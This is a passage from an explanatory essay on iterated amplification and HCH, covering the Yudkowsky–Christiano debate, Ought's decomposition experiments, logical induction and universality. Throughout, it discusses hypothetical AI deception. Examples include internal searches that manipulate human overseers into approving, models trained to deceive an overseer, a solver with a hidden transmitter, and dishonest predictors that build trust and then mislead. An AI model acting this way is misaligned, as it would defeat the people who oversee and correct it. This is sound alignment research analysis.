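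Yudkowsky asked how such a group would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Training normally adjusts a network's numbers in whichever direction reduces its errors. It can go faster if it also accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the numbers change, which is recorded in a table called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, this table would have a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation gets much of the benefit without writing the table out. In Yudkowsky's example, each helper runs for at most a day in total. It starts out knowing arithmetic and is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day.

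A helper can leave notes, but its successor has to learn the algebra again before it can use them. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, which he admitted was already slightly obsolete, because it seems to have no simple human metaphor. People can partly understand second derivatives by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. Even if there were one, people who don't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He could see the helpers succeeding only by carrying out the steps of a program that understands calculus, as a dog might if trained to operate a computer. The program would then do the reasoning, and the helpers couldn't tell whether it was using the method for good or harm.

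The group might also come to contain a search for the outputs the helpers approve of most. If that search is much more capable than the helpers, Yudkowsky expects it to find messages that manipulate them into approving.

The objection is weaker if the helpers live longer and are more capable. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things", though he still saw ways for it to go wrong. But Christiano had told him that each helper could run for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the helpers would also be less intelligent than an average person, and he wasn't sure that a group like that would ever invent the wheel. Longer-lived, more capable helpers would cost more to train on and be harder to imitate accurately.

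Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, because Go has a precise measure of success that keeps every round of improvement on course. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Someone could train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, then run that network for even longer. The play would still stop improving, and nothing outside the network would show that it had. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an unlimited time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

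### Christiano's reply

Christiano agrees that aligned helpers can carry out a process with a harmful aim. In the exchange MIRI published, he relies on his narrower claim that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, which are processes that select among possibilities by how well they score.

Suppose a roomful of clerks multiplies two very long numbers, with each clerk handling a few digits. None of them understands the result, but nobody needs to worry about the procedure's aims, because it doesn't search for ways to achieve anything. Then suppose the clerks rate thousands of draft letters by how persuasive they find them, and send the best ones back for redrafting. Over many rounds, this process will favour letters that exploit the clerks' weaknesses, even if every clerk is honest. Christiano's plan depends on H being able to build great ability from procedures like the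 multiplication without including any like the letter selection.

If that is possible, the helpers don't have to understand everything they jointly produce, but somebody has to be able to recognise a harmful search in the procedures the helpers follow. Christiano lists a better understanding of "the forms of optimization that cause trouble" among his approach's remaining difficulties. A theory of agency could contribute to the amplification step here. Yudkowsky had asked for a true assumption, narrower than "aligned parts make an aligned whole", that could support trust in the group. A theorem about when a group of aligned helpers stays aligned would provide one. Christiano doesn't expect it to come from MIRI's existing topics, and thinks philosophical problems are easier to work on within a concrete scheme than in the abstract.

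Yudkowsky's argument refutes any version of amplification that simply assumes the whole group is aligned. It doesn't establish that safe amplification is impossible without a formal theory of agency. For that, he would have to show that every group able to do such hard intellectual work must contain a dangerous search, and that only a theory of agency could make the search safe. His example makes the first claim plausible for helpers who live for a day, but he has no proof.

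Christiano said the remaining disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. The two of them would look for simple tasks on which they expected different results, then try them. He did not plan to test Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

### Splits that someone supplied in advance

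In some decomposition experiments the helpers are told how to split the task, and in others they have to work it out themselves. Results have been much better when the helpers are told, but only the other experiments are closely relevant to Yudkowsky's example, because nobody knows in advance how to divide up the work of inventing something.

Christiano and colleagues wrote the splits for their five artificial tasks themselves. In one task, the model has to add up the values of a function over every string of zeros and ones that fits a pattern with blanks, such as 0??1?0. H fills the first blank with a 0 and then with a 1, asks for the total in each case, and adds the two. In another, the model has to find the shortest route through a network of 64 points. When H needs the best first step, it asks the model for its current guess, compares this with another candidate, and keeps whichever seems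 closer. This sub-question is no smaller than the original, but the model's answers to it improve over training. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below.

One piece of software showed how little the helpers need to understand. It is described in a progress update by Ought (2018), a nonprofit that studied whether people can solve hard problems in small, mostly separate pieces. The software stores the steps a person takes in answering a question and reuses them when a similar question comes up. Derek Elkins, who wrote it, showed it how to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation, and it could then evaluate every other expression by itself. A question-answering group can therefore, in principle, compute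 anything that a computer can. But this is also the situation that worried Yudkowsky, in which people apply small fixed rules to a program whose purpose they don't know.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the first large test on a natural task. It used a fixed rule to cut novels into chunks. A version of GPT-3, trained on people's summaries and preferences, summarised each chunk, then summarised the summaries, usually ten to thirteen at a time, until it had one summary of the whole book. To help it follow the story, the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level. The people who judged its work didn't have to read the books. Asking them to do so would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

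Most of the resulting summaries were sensible, but only about 5% of the books got one as good as a human summary. Wu and colleagues found that the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. One model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* jumps from his political career to someone called Laura having breast cancer, and then to US policy in the Middle East. A reader with the whole tree of summaries can trace a stray fact like this to the passage it came from, but it is harder to trace why a summary misses what the whole book is about, because the mistake may not have happened at any one point. Wu and colleagues said it was still an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

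Much longer chains of work have since become possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A model that tries to write out the whole solution usually succeeds with up to five or six disks and almost always fails with more. Meyerson and colleagues instead called the model separately for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

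They also had the calls vote. For every move they collected answers until one was k votes ahead of all the others. If a single call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. If one call in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the rate they observed, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting, about 35% with a required lead of two votes, and about 99.9% with a lead of three. They required a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

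The formula assumes that the calls make their mistakes independently, and this was not quite true. One move took 18 rounds of voting. It helped to discard very long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs that the model had become confused. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. In amplification the helpers are copies of one model, so a false belief they all share would win every vote, and a manipulative message might sway them all.

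Meyerson and colleagues suggest that extreme decomposition makes AI safer, since a helper with one narrow job is easier to confine and audit, and separate helpers would find it harder to collude. That seems right for tasks that people already understand. A helper that moves one disk can't tell whether the tower should be moved. The process was safe because the researchers understood the puzzle and the strategy, but nobody could have understood Hessian-free optimisation that way before it existed. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only the first.

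### Splits that the helpers had to find

In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT. Each participant saw one small part of the work at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or divide it into sub-questions for others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

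Another set of trials came closer to Yudkowsky's picture of short-lived helpers working in sequence. Participants took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for the next person. They took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, an average of about seventy minutes per puzzle, and solved four. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and strangers sometimes introduced bugs that the next person had no reason to suspect, which may partly explain the low success rate. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one useful split. A puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. However, programmers already think of a primality test as a separate piece, and someone inventing a new kind of mathematics may not have such pieces to hand out.

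In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers in this way to judging them, partly because any interesting task seemed to need an extremely large tree of sub-questions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters, never the whole review, and could ask two experts who had read it up to six questions. One of the experts was trying to deceive the judge. Each question started a new contest, in which another judge decided which expert's reply to believe. These trees also became too large. One ran for over two months, and 22 people worked through 195 assignments without reaching an answer.

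Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies they found worked only for this game and these reviews. It concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time, and that a background in probability and logic would help them. Some critics of amplification argue that the helpers would need a finished theory of agency to know what to do. Ought's experience only slightly supports this claim, since ordinary probability and logic fall far short of such a theory.

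The last of these experiments, Ought (2020), gave the clearest numbers. Experts made claims about film reviews, some clearly true and some clearly false, and supported each claim with sub-claims and quotations. Other experts chose quotations that counted against the claims. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method judged 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought had already seen the data when it chose the cut-offs that gave this result. With two other settings, the accuracy was 59% and 55%, not much better than the 51% from calling every claim false.

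The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who had read the whole review could tell that they were probably adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence was scattered, so it was hard to find a short quotation that corrected the impression. The group could therefore get it wrong even if every judge was careful and honest, because correcting the mistake depended on seeing the whole review, which no judge had done. Ought expected larger trees to reduce such errors. Wei Dai, commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), said that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find any later ones.

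These results suggest that people do not easily find good ways to split a question, but they are weak evidence against amplification itself. The participants had little practice and no trained models to take over the lower levels of the tree. The failures also do not suggest that the participants needed a theory of agency, since the judges of the film claims mostly lacked context and easier steps.

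Researchers have also had models find the splits themselves. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 to break factual questions into web searches, and the system answered about 30% of a standard set correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells there are in a small frog, the model's steps matched people's only 15% of the time. In a more recent preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some models propose ways of dividing a task in two. Other models voted on the proposals and on how to join the results, and others solved the smallest pieces. The researchers call the results promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which already has a well-known step-by-step method. Neither experiment tested models on a problem whose parts nobody has yet identified.

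These experiments all measure whether a group can get the right answer. To test Yudkowsky's argument about alignment, someone would have to start with helpers whose aims are known to be good, combine them on work that none of them understands, and look for harmful aims in what the group does. Harmful behaviour by a large group, such as a thousand agents joining in an attack when they were supposed to work separately, would not test his argument unless someone had first shown that each agent was aligned.

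## Whether a finished theory of agency would tell the helpers what to do

The people in Ought's experiments had no general method for dividing up a question. A theory of good reasoning might supply one, and in 2017 Christiano claimed that it would. In the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he wrote that anyone who solved agent foundations would definitely solve "capability amplification", his term for making a group more capable than its members. He also wrote that solving amplification would not solve agent foundations. Wei Dai replied that he didn't understand how solving agent foundations would solve amplification.

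### The reduction

Christiano's reason is that MIRI's programme and amplification both have to break thinking into small steps. MIRI's traditional goal is a breakdown explicit enough to run on transistors, with steps such as making one logical deduction, adjusting the probability of one hypothesis, or reasoning one step back from a goal to something that would bring it about. Amplification needs steps that people can carry out, and people can do everything on MIRI's list as well as many things that nobody knows how to specify for a machine. A complete list for machines should therefore work for the helpers too.

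Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. A finished theory of agency breaks good thinking into explicit steps that a machine can carry out.
2. People can carry out all of those steps.
3. The steps are enough to answer H's questions in the way H would want.
4. A group of people can get through the steps fast enough to produce training examples.
5. The reasons for trusting the steps on a machine still apply when people carry them out.

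If all five are true, H can hand the steps to the helpers and has a safe amplification step.

It is hard to dispute that people can carry out the steps, since Ought's software had already shown that a question-answering group can in principle run any program. Wei Dai objects to the premise that the steps would give H what H wants. He granted that a complete design for a friendly AI would be enough, because the helpers could emulate it. But agent foundations might produce something narrower, such as a way for an agent with well-defined values to keep them while it modifies itself. He couldn't see how that would help a group of short-lived people who don't know their own values. The theory might prescribe an exhaustive search for the action that is best according to the agent's utility function (a rule that scores every outcome), but H has no utility function to use in the search.

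In the transit example, H cares about commuting times and flood risk but has no formula for trading one against the other. A theory that recommends the design with the highest expected score is no help until somebody supplies the scores. The objection is weaker for steps that only form beliefs. A helper who estimates the cost of a tunnel needs a good way to weigh evidence, which doesn't require a utility function. So a theory that doesn't specify values could still improve the group's factual answers.

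The obvious repair is to add an account of what H values. HRAD would not provide one, because MIRI's 2014 agenda put value learning outside HRAD. MIRI's best-known proposal on values is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Christiano said it had avoided some of the criticism his own ideas received only because it was too vague to criticise in the same way. He thought anyone who tried to define it satisfactorily would probably have to follow the path he had taken in trying to define idealised human deliberation, which also led to HCH. If he is right, the repaired premise assumes something close to what amplification is trying to build, so it would be no surprise that a finished theory solves amplification.

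The premise about speed also depends on more than the theory is meant to provide. Dewey's description of a finished theory ignores efficiency, while Christiano had in mind a version efficient enough to give its builders a decisive advantage. The difference can be large. If a plan consists of twenty decisions with ten options each, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a million helpers who each checked one plan per second would need about three million years to check them all. A distilled model might learn a shortcut, but only if the helpers first finished enough examples for it to learn from.

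Even if the reduction works, it puts the helpers in the same position as Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, so trust in the group would have to rest on the theory instead of on the helpers' good judgement. This removes the main attraction of using people, though it isn't a flaw in the reduction itself.

### If amplification is the easier problem

If the reduction holds, a finished theory would be enough for the amplification step, which is consistent with the strict claim. But Christiano also said that someone could solve amplification without solving agent foundations, which contradicts it.

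Christiano argues that a designer who works with transistors has to figure out every response in advance, while a person can respond to cases as they arise. There are therefore more ways to divide work among people than among machines, and one of them might succeed even if no theory describes it. This counts against the strict claim, but it doesn't show that any of the extra ways is safe. Christiano accepts that working everything out in advance gives people a correspondingly better reason to think that a way of dividing the work will succeed and preserve alignment. Amplification may therefore be easier to do but harder to be sure about. Someone who holds the ordering claim could accept all of this and still want the theory first.

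An easier problem can still be hard. Wei Dai pointed to notes that Christiano had added to a March 2016 post of his. In them, Christiano described meta-execution, his early proposal for the amplification step, as the ingredient furthest from existing machine learning practice, and said it was not obvious that it could work at all.

Wei Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how well each kind of AI would have to perform. Wei Dai said that MIRI's AI wouldn't need to match every rival in every field because MIRI, as he understood it, planned to convert other researchers to its design or gain a decisive lead in a few important areas. He said an amplified system would have to keep up with rivals whose owners let them use any technique, however dangerous. Christiano replied that he would like amplification to be that competitive but didn't consider it a requirement, and that a fair comparison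 would set both approaches the same goal. That seems right, because if a lead in a few areas is enough for MIRI's AI, it is also enough for an amplified one. Another commenter thought neither approach was likely to draw the field away from unsafe designs, because safe designs would probably continue to perform much worse.

### A market in mathematical claims

The nearest thing agent foundations has to a finished piece of theory is an account of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a defect in ordinary probability theory. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of the second as of the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement of mathematics follows from any other. A perfect reasoner must therefore be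 as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Real reasoners, including H's helpers, need some way to hold sensible beliefs about such statements before they have worked them out.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow process publishes proofs day by day. Traders use the price history to decide what to buy and sell, and the reasoner has to trade with them at the listed prices.

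Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. By day 10 the trader has spent $5 on ten shares. If a proof appears that day, the shares are worth $10, and each share bought after that earns 50 cents without risk. By day 1,000 the trader has made $500 without ever risking more than $5, and the profit grows without limit if the price never changes.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every possibility that the published proofs still leave open. Prices meet the logical induction criterion, and are called a logical inductor, if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) exploits the market.

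The criterion also covers statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose mathematicians can prove that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either separately. A trader who buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents spends $5. Once the joint proof appears, the two holdings together are worth at least $10. To avoid repeating such losses forever, the market must eventually make the two prices add up to at least $1. Similarly, if the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents for large n.

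Statements about the market itself cause another difficulty. Suppose a statement is true if its own price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so no price would satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. They use this to prove that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. The program combines more and more traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade.

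*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the result, describes it as a partial solution. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm impractical. It wastes computing resources. It also doesn't decide what to think about next, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, whereas H's helpers need to know which sub-question to ask today.

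The 2018 post *My take on agent foundations* argues that the logical induction criterion matters more than the algorithm, which only shows that the criterion can be met. On this reading, researchers should not expect a safe AI to contain a logical induction module, but they could test whether a system, perhaps an opaque neural network, meets the criterion and so avoids "epistemic pits", errors it would never recover from. The post suggests that such formal properties could help guarantee that the distilled models in ALBA, an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, stay aligned.

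As it stands, the criterion can't do that. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" rose to $1 after day 1,000 and stayed there, the trader's profit would stop at $500 and the market could still meet the criterion. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets it. A distilled model gives a finite number of answers before H has to decide whether to trust it, and those answers are compatible with both passing and failing. A commenter on the post also denied that verification was the purpose, saying that logical induction gives developers a better idea of what good reasoning is, so that they aren't "flying blind" when they build something that reasons. That may well be true, but this help is much less specific than a list of steps.

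### HCH as one day in the market

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has connected logical induction more directly with amplification. He models HCH as a person with access to a "bounded reflective oracle", an imaginary device that reports the output of programs, including programs that consult the device. The bounds limit how long each program can run and how many nested calls it can set off, much as a practical version of HCH would limit each person's time and the size of the tree.

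Someone given such a device wouldn't know at first how to use it to answer questions. Demski imagines a market in which each trader is a strategy for using it. Some strategies make small corrections to the market's current answer, while others work out an answer from scratch. Feedback on past questions gives more weight to the strategies that did well. On any one day, the market can answer a question by using its own answers to further questions, as HCH does, but its strategies may be better the next day.

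HCH doesn't improve in this way, because it amplifies a fixed person at a fixed moment. In Demski's comparison, an entire HCH tree corresponds to a single moment in a logical inductor's development. The theory of logical induction describes how the inductor improves from there. It also includes a theorem, with no counterpart for HCH, that a logical inductor gives its later beliefs more weight than its present ones.

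Demski thinks this matters because the human's job in HCH is hard. People don't automatically know how to approach every question, and they can learn to do it better. Ought's participants had that trouble, but his comparison doesn't give them a method. Amplifying a person in HCH requires only a way to get that person's answers to questions, but doing it by logical induction would require knowing how the person's beliefs are structured, and Demski says he doesn't know how to define the result for a human. He isn't sure the analogy is useful for anything. He would like a version of amplification that learns better strategies over time, or a proof that the process deserves trust if people eventually notice and correct every inconsistency that an efficient trader could exploit.

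A commenter replied that HCH relies on deliberation, while the logical induction algorithm relies on trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it may favour strategies that have aims of their own. Such a strategy could give a thousand excellent answers, gain a great deal of weight, and then use that weight to mislead people about one question that matters to it. It would lose weight only after it had misled them, and the market could still meet the logical induction criterion. Demski agreed that the algorithm is a poor design for an AI, but defended the criterion as an account of what it means for beliefs to improve with thought. The most developed result in agent foundations therefore gives no guarantee about the next answer, which is what a safe loop would need most.

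### Universality

Christiano has also tried to write a formal theory specifically for amplification. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks whether a large enough team of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work well even though people fundamentally can't understand them. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows whatever the system it oversees knows. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is universal.

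To define it, Christiano first needs a way to say what a system believes. This is simple for the overseer, because one can ask it. But the overseen system might answer dishonestly or not at all, so he considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For instance, an observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a pawn is worth a certain amount. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were composite, it in some sense knows that the number is prime.

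The overseer's beliefs then have to be better than any of these. It would be too much to ask that they be more accurate about everything, since even learning a true fact can push some of a person's other estimates the wrong way. Christiano relies instead on the judgement of an observer with expectations E. Call the overseer's expectations E₁ and the system's E₂. The overseer dominates the system if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

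E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

In words, the observer's best estimate of X is what the observer expects the overseer to estimate, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose an amplified group puts the chance that a tunnel will flood at 2%, and one reading of a model's internal workings suggests that the model's estimate is 10%. If the group dominates the model, an observer who learns both figures will settle on 2%, because the group must already have allowed for whatever led the model to 10%. If the higher figure still worries the observer, the model may be using information that the group has missed.

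No fixed overseer could dominate every possible system, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the system. He hopes an overseer only a constant factor larger than the system will be enough. He also distinguishes an ideal case, in which the group finds the best possible arguments, from a practical one, in which the group can inspect the system's training or internal activity.

A universal overseer would justify a short argument for safety. Suppose the overseer rewards a model's actions according to how good the overseer expects the results to be, and the model always picks the action with the higher reward. The overseer then expects the chosen action to turn out better than the alternative. The observer trusts the overseer's expectations over both the model's and the observer's own, so the observer should expect this too. If the model proposed a computer design with a hidden weakness that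 would let an attacker take control, the overseer would know about the weakness and could refuse the design. However, the argument covers only what the model knows at the time, and it assumes that the model's behaviour doesn't change in new situations.

Christiano hopes to use the same property against harmful searches inside the group, the danger he and Yudkowsky had discussed. Other copies would look for the strongest reason to think that a piece of the group's work was harmful and then judge whether it was. Three separate checks would decide by majority. If each check went wrong once in 100,000 times, independently of the others, at least two would go wrong about three times in ten billion. The calculation fails if the same input is likely to corrupt all three, as a manipulative message might.

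Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, treats universality as a formal version of honesty, meaning that a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other reading of its beliefs. He notes that training might search for a way to deceive the overseer and store only the result, as something like a table of which action to take in each situation. Nobody would attribute beliefs to a table, so the finished model could count as honest. The overseer therefore has to understand the whole training process as well as the model it produces. In the comments, Christiano said Hubinger's definition was probably the better approach in the long run, and he expected the right definition to work both for overseeing models and for securing HCH.

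### Where the definition stopped

Christiano never presented his definition as finished. He admits that he can't say exactly what makes a way of attributing beliefs "reasonable", beyond the intuition that the hard thinking shouldn't happen in the attribution itself. A commenter objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behaviour without making assumptions about how rational it is. The definition partly avoids this objection because it doesn't require choosing a single correct attribution, but it still needs a boundary between reasonable attributions and absurd ones.

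The dependence on an observer also has odd consequences. If the observer has just thought of a random number, a universal overseer must know that number too. A group of engineers might find an overseer universal when the public, who know different things, would not. The problem gets worse if H's helpers see only short, simple messages, as Christiano wants them to for protection against manipulation. The helpers then lose some of what they know, so an ordinary observer can't regard them as universal. Someone equally limited might be a fairer judge, but we would need a reason to trust that person's viewpoint. Christiano said in the comments that he suspected this problem came from a deficient definition, which he expected to change.

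Christiano was most worried about reasoning that works when people can't see why. If a system draws conclusions from explicit axioms, the group can check whether the axioms explain past data and then follow the same deductions. If the system predicts events by simulating every atom in a room, the group must also work out which atoms make up Alice and Bob. His hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints. Its forecasts are good, and the other entries in the table seem to contain information about the world, but nobody knows what they stand for. He hopes the group could find an interpretation that explains both the constraints and the good forecasts more simply than coincidence would. He calls this speculative, partly because he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to such a case.

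Christiano also thought that none of his practical proposals would be universal without additional mechanisms. Other people were still publishing attempts to clarify the idea in December 2021. One of them rewrote the definition without the word "belief", arguing that Christiano had used it to mean more than one thing.

The subject matter here is agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant and Demski, both central to MIRI's mathematical work, made some of the points in Hubinger's post. Christiano ran into the same obstacles as MIRI. Asking what a program would have done if a prime number had been composite means reasoning about a logically impossible situation. An agent that is certain to take the $10 does something similar when it asks what would follow from taking the $5. Christiano's facts Φ must meet a continuity condition to avoid paradoxes of self-reference, and the traders in logical induction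 face a similar restriction for the same reason. The account of reasoning that Christiano needed for the stock market program is part of the problem of logical uncertainty.

The aim is narrower than HRAD's, though. Universality concerns the relation between an overseer and the system it oversees, and doesn't specify how the overseer reasons. If it counts as agent foundations, amplification needs a much smaller theory than the one MIRI set out to find. Amplification may not need even that to be safe, because HCH either is or isn't universal, whether or not anyone has defined the word. The definition matters to people who want to know whether the system is universal before they rely on it, and their case for theory is the ordering claim.

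## Training a fast model to copy the slow group

In the distillation step, one fast model learns to reproduce the slow group's answers. Even if the group deserves complete trust, the model deserves it only if training has carried over whatever made the group trustworthy.

An exact copy of the group would raise no new worry. It would give each possible answer to a question with the same probability as the group would, so it could do only the good or harm that the group would have done. Yudkowsky finds exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme. In the exchange that MIRI published, he contrasts an exact copy of a good person, which would use only means that the person would use, with a model trained to win people's approval, which may learn to do so by means those people would reject.

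Real training uses a finite number of examples and leaves some error, so the copy is never exact. Whether this step is safe depends on what kind of errors remain.

### X and only X

Suppose someone wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily run a candidate program, check whether it solves the cube and count its moves, and an AI system can learn to write good solvers from that score alone. But a solver that also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals would score just as high. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. People want a program designed to do X, here solving the cube, and nothing else, but they can easily test only whether it does X. A team that doesn't care about the difference can just train on the score, but Yudkowsky thinks difficulties of this general kind could easily add two years to a careful team's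 work.

Christiano describes the problem slightly differently. He says that training that selects only for X can produce a system that pursues some other aim, Y. On this account, the system that wrote the solver included the hidden transmitter because it had a use for it.

They agree that exact imitation would avoid the problem, since an exact copy of H would write a plain solver if H would. With an inexact copy, it matters how people measure the error. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less intelligent, but he would not trust a copy merely because its output was numerically close to the original's, since a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with a small change. In a flood plan, one wrong digit in a pump's capacity might be enough. He also rejects the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell the machine from a human, as a standard,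 because passing it would rule out only the faults that a person can detect. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the few answers that differ may be the ones that matter.

### The power needed to imitate

Yudkowsky also thinks accurate imitation is harder than it looks, because an imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it copies, plus whatever it uses to do the copying. Building a Go program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, would be harder than building one that could beat him. People are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

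An AI that could imitate people exactly would have to be extremely powerful, probably more intelligent than anyone alive. Somebody would have to build it before amplification could start, when nobody would have a reason to trust it. A weaker AI would be less dangerous, but its copies would be less accurate, and Yudkowsky doesn't know how quickly the guarantee of safety disappears as accuracy falls. Errors could also build up, because each new model imitates a group that already contains imitations. If builders had some other way to make a powerful AI imitate people faithfully, he asks, why wouldn't they use it to align the AI directly?

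Christiano replied that he doesn't consider perfect imitation plausible and that his approach doesn't depend on it. He wants copies that may "mess up all over the place" but definitely don't contain the kind of optimisation that causes harm. If the copies' only mistakes come from a lack of skill, those mistakes make the next group less capable but not untrustworthy.

The dilemma is a serious problem for any plan that relies on accuracy alone for safety. Christiano's plan relies instead on the absence of harmful optimisation, which has to be checked separately from accuracy because an inaccurate model can be free of harmful optimisation and a very accurate one can have a harmful aim.

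### Catching a dishonest predictor

Christiano once suggested to Yudkowsky, as an illustration, that builders could train a million different predictors of what a person would write. With enough variety, at least one should aim only to predict faithfully. The builders would compare the predictions, ask real people wherever they differed, and discard any predictors that proved unfaithful. Yudkowsky tried to work out how much human labour this would take.

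He imagined a group whose members send a quadrillion messages, a billion of which a bad predictor could falsify to serve its purpose. If the predictor gives each of those false messages a probability of one in a million, about a thousand of them will appear every time the group runs.

The extra probability has to come from somewhere. A bad predictor gives the genuine message only 0.999999 times the probability that an honest one gives it, so each comparison with a real person shifts the odds against it by that tiny factor. After N comparisons, its odds relative to an honest predictor have changed by a factor of

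(1 − 1/1,000,000)^N ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000)

A million comparisons therefore give evidence of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Reaching 1000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons, since the natural logarithm of 1000 is 6.9. Each comparison uses one day of a person's work, so 100 people working every day would need about 190 years. Yudkowsky thought that finding even 100 people trustworthy enough to take part would be very hard.

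With a million predictors, the number of days doubles to about 14 million, because some bad predictors can take a lead by guessing correctly on details that nobody could foresee. If a million people each guess ten coin flips, about a thousand will get them all right, and each will look roughly 1000 times better than an honest forecaster who gave every flip a 50% chance. The builders have to overcome that lead before they can gain 1000-to-1 evidence in the other direction. Yudkowsky thought they might need about 14 million days for every bad predictor, though he wasn't sure. He also didn't see how anyone could compare the predictors' complete tables of probabilities without impossible amounts of computing power.

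Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however rare the false messages became. He offered no proof, but he called this a tricky mathematical problem of a kind that people are good at, and not very worrying compared with the others. After five more minutes' thought, Yudkowsky himself added that he might see a way to manage with fewer samples.

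Christiano had lost confidence in large collections of predictors, partly because a million might not be enough. He agreed that a method a million times slower than its rivals was useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. The arithmetic therefore counts against a scheme he no longer favoured, but it still illustrates how little ordinary testing reveals about a rare failure that serves some purpose. If a model does something terrible on one input in a million, a million random tests have only a 63% chance of including such an input.

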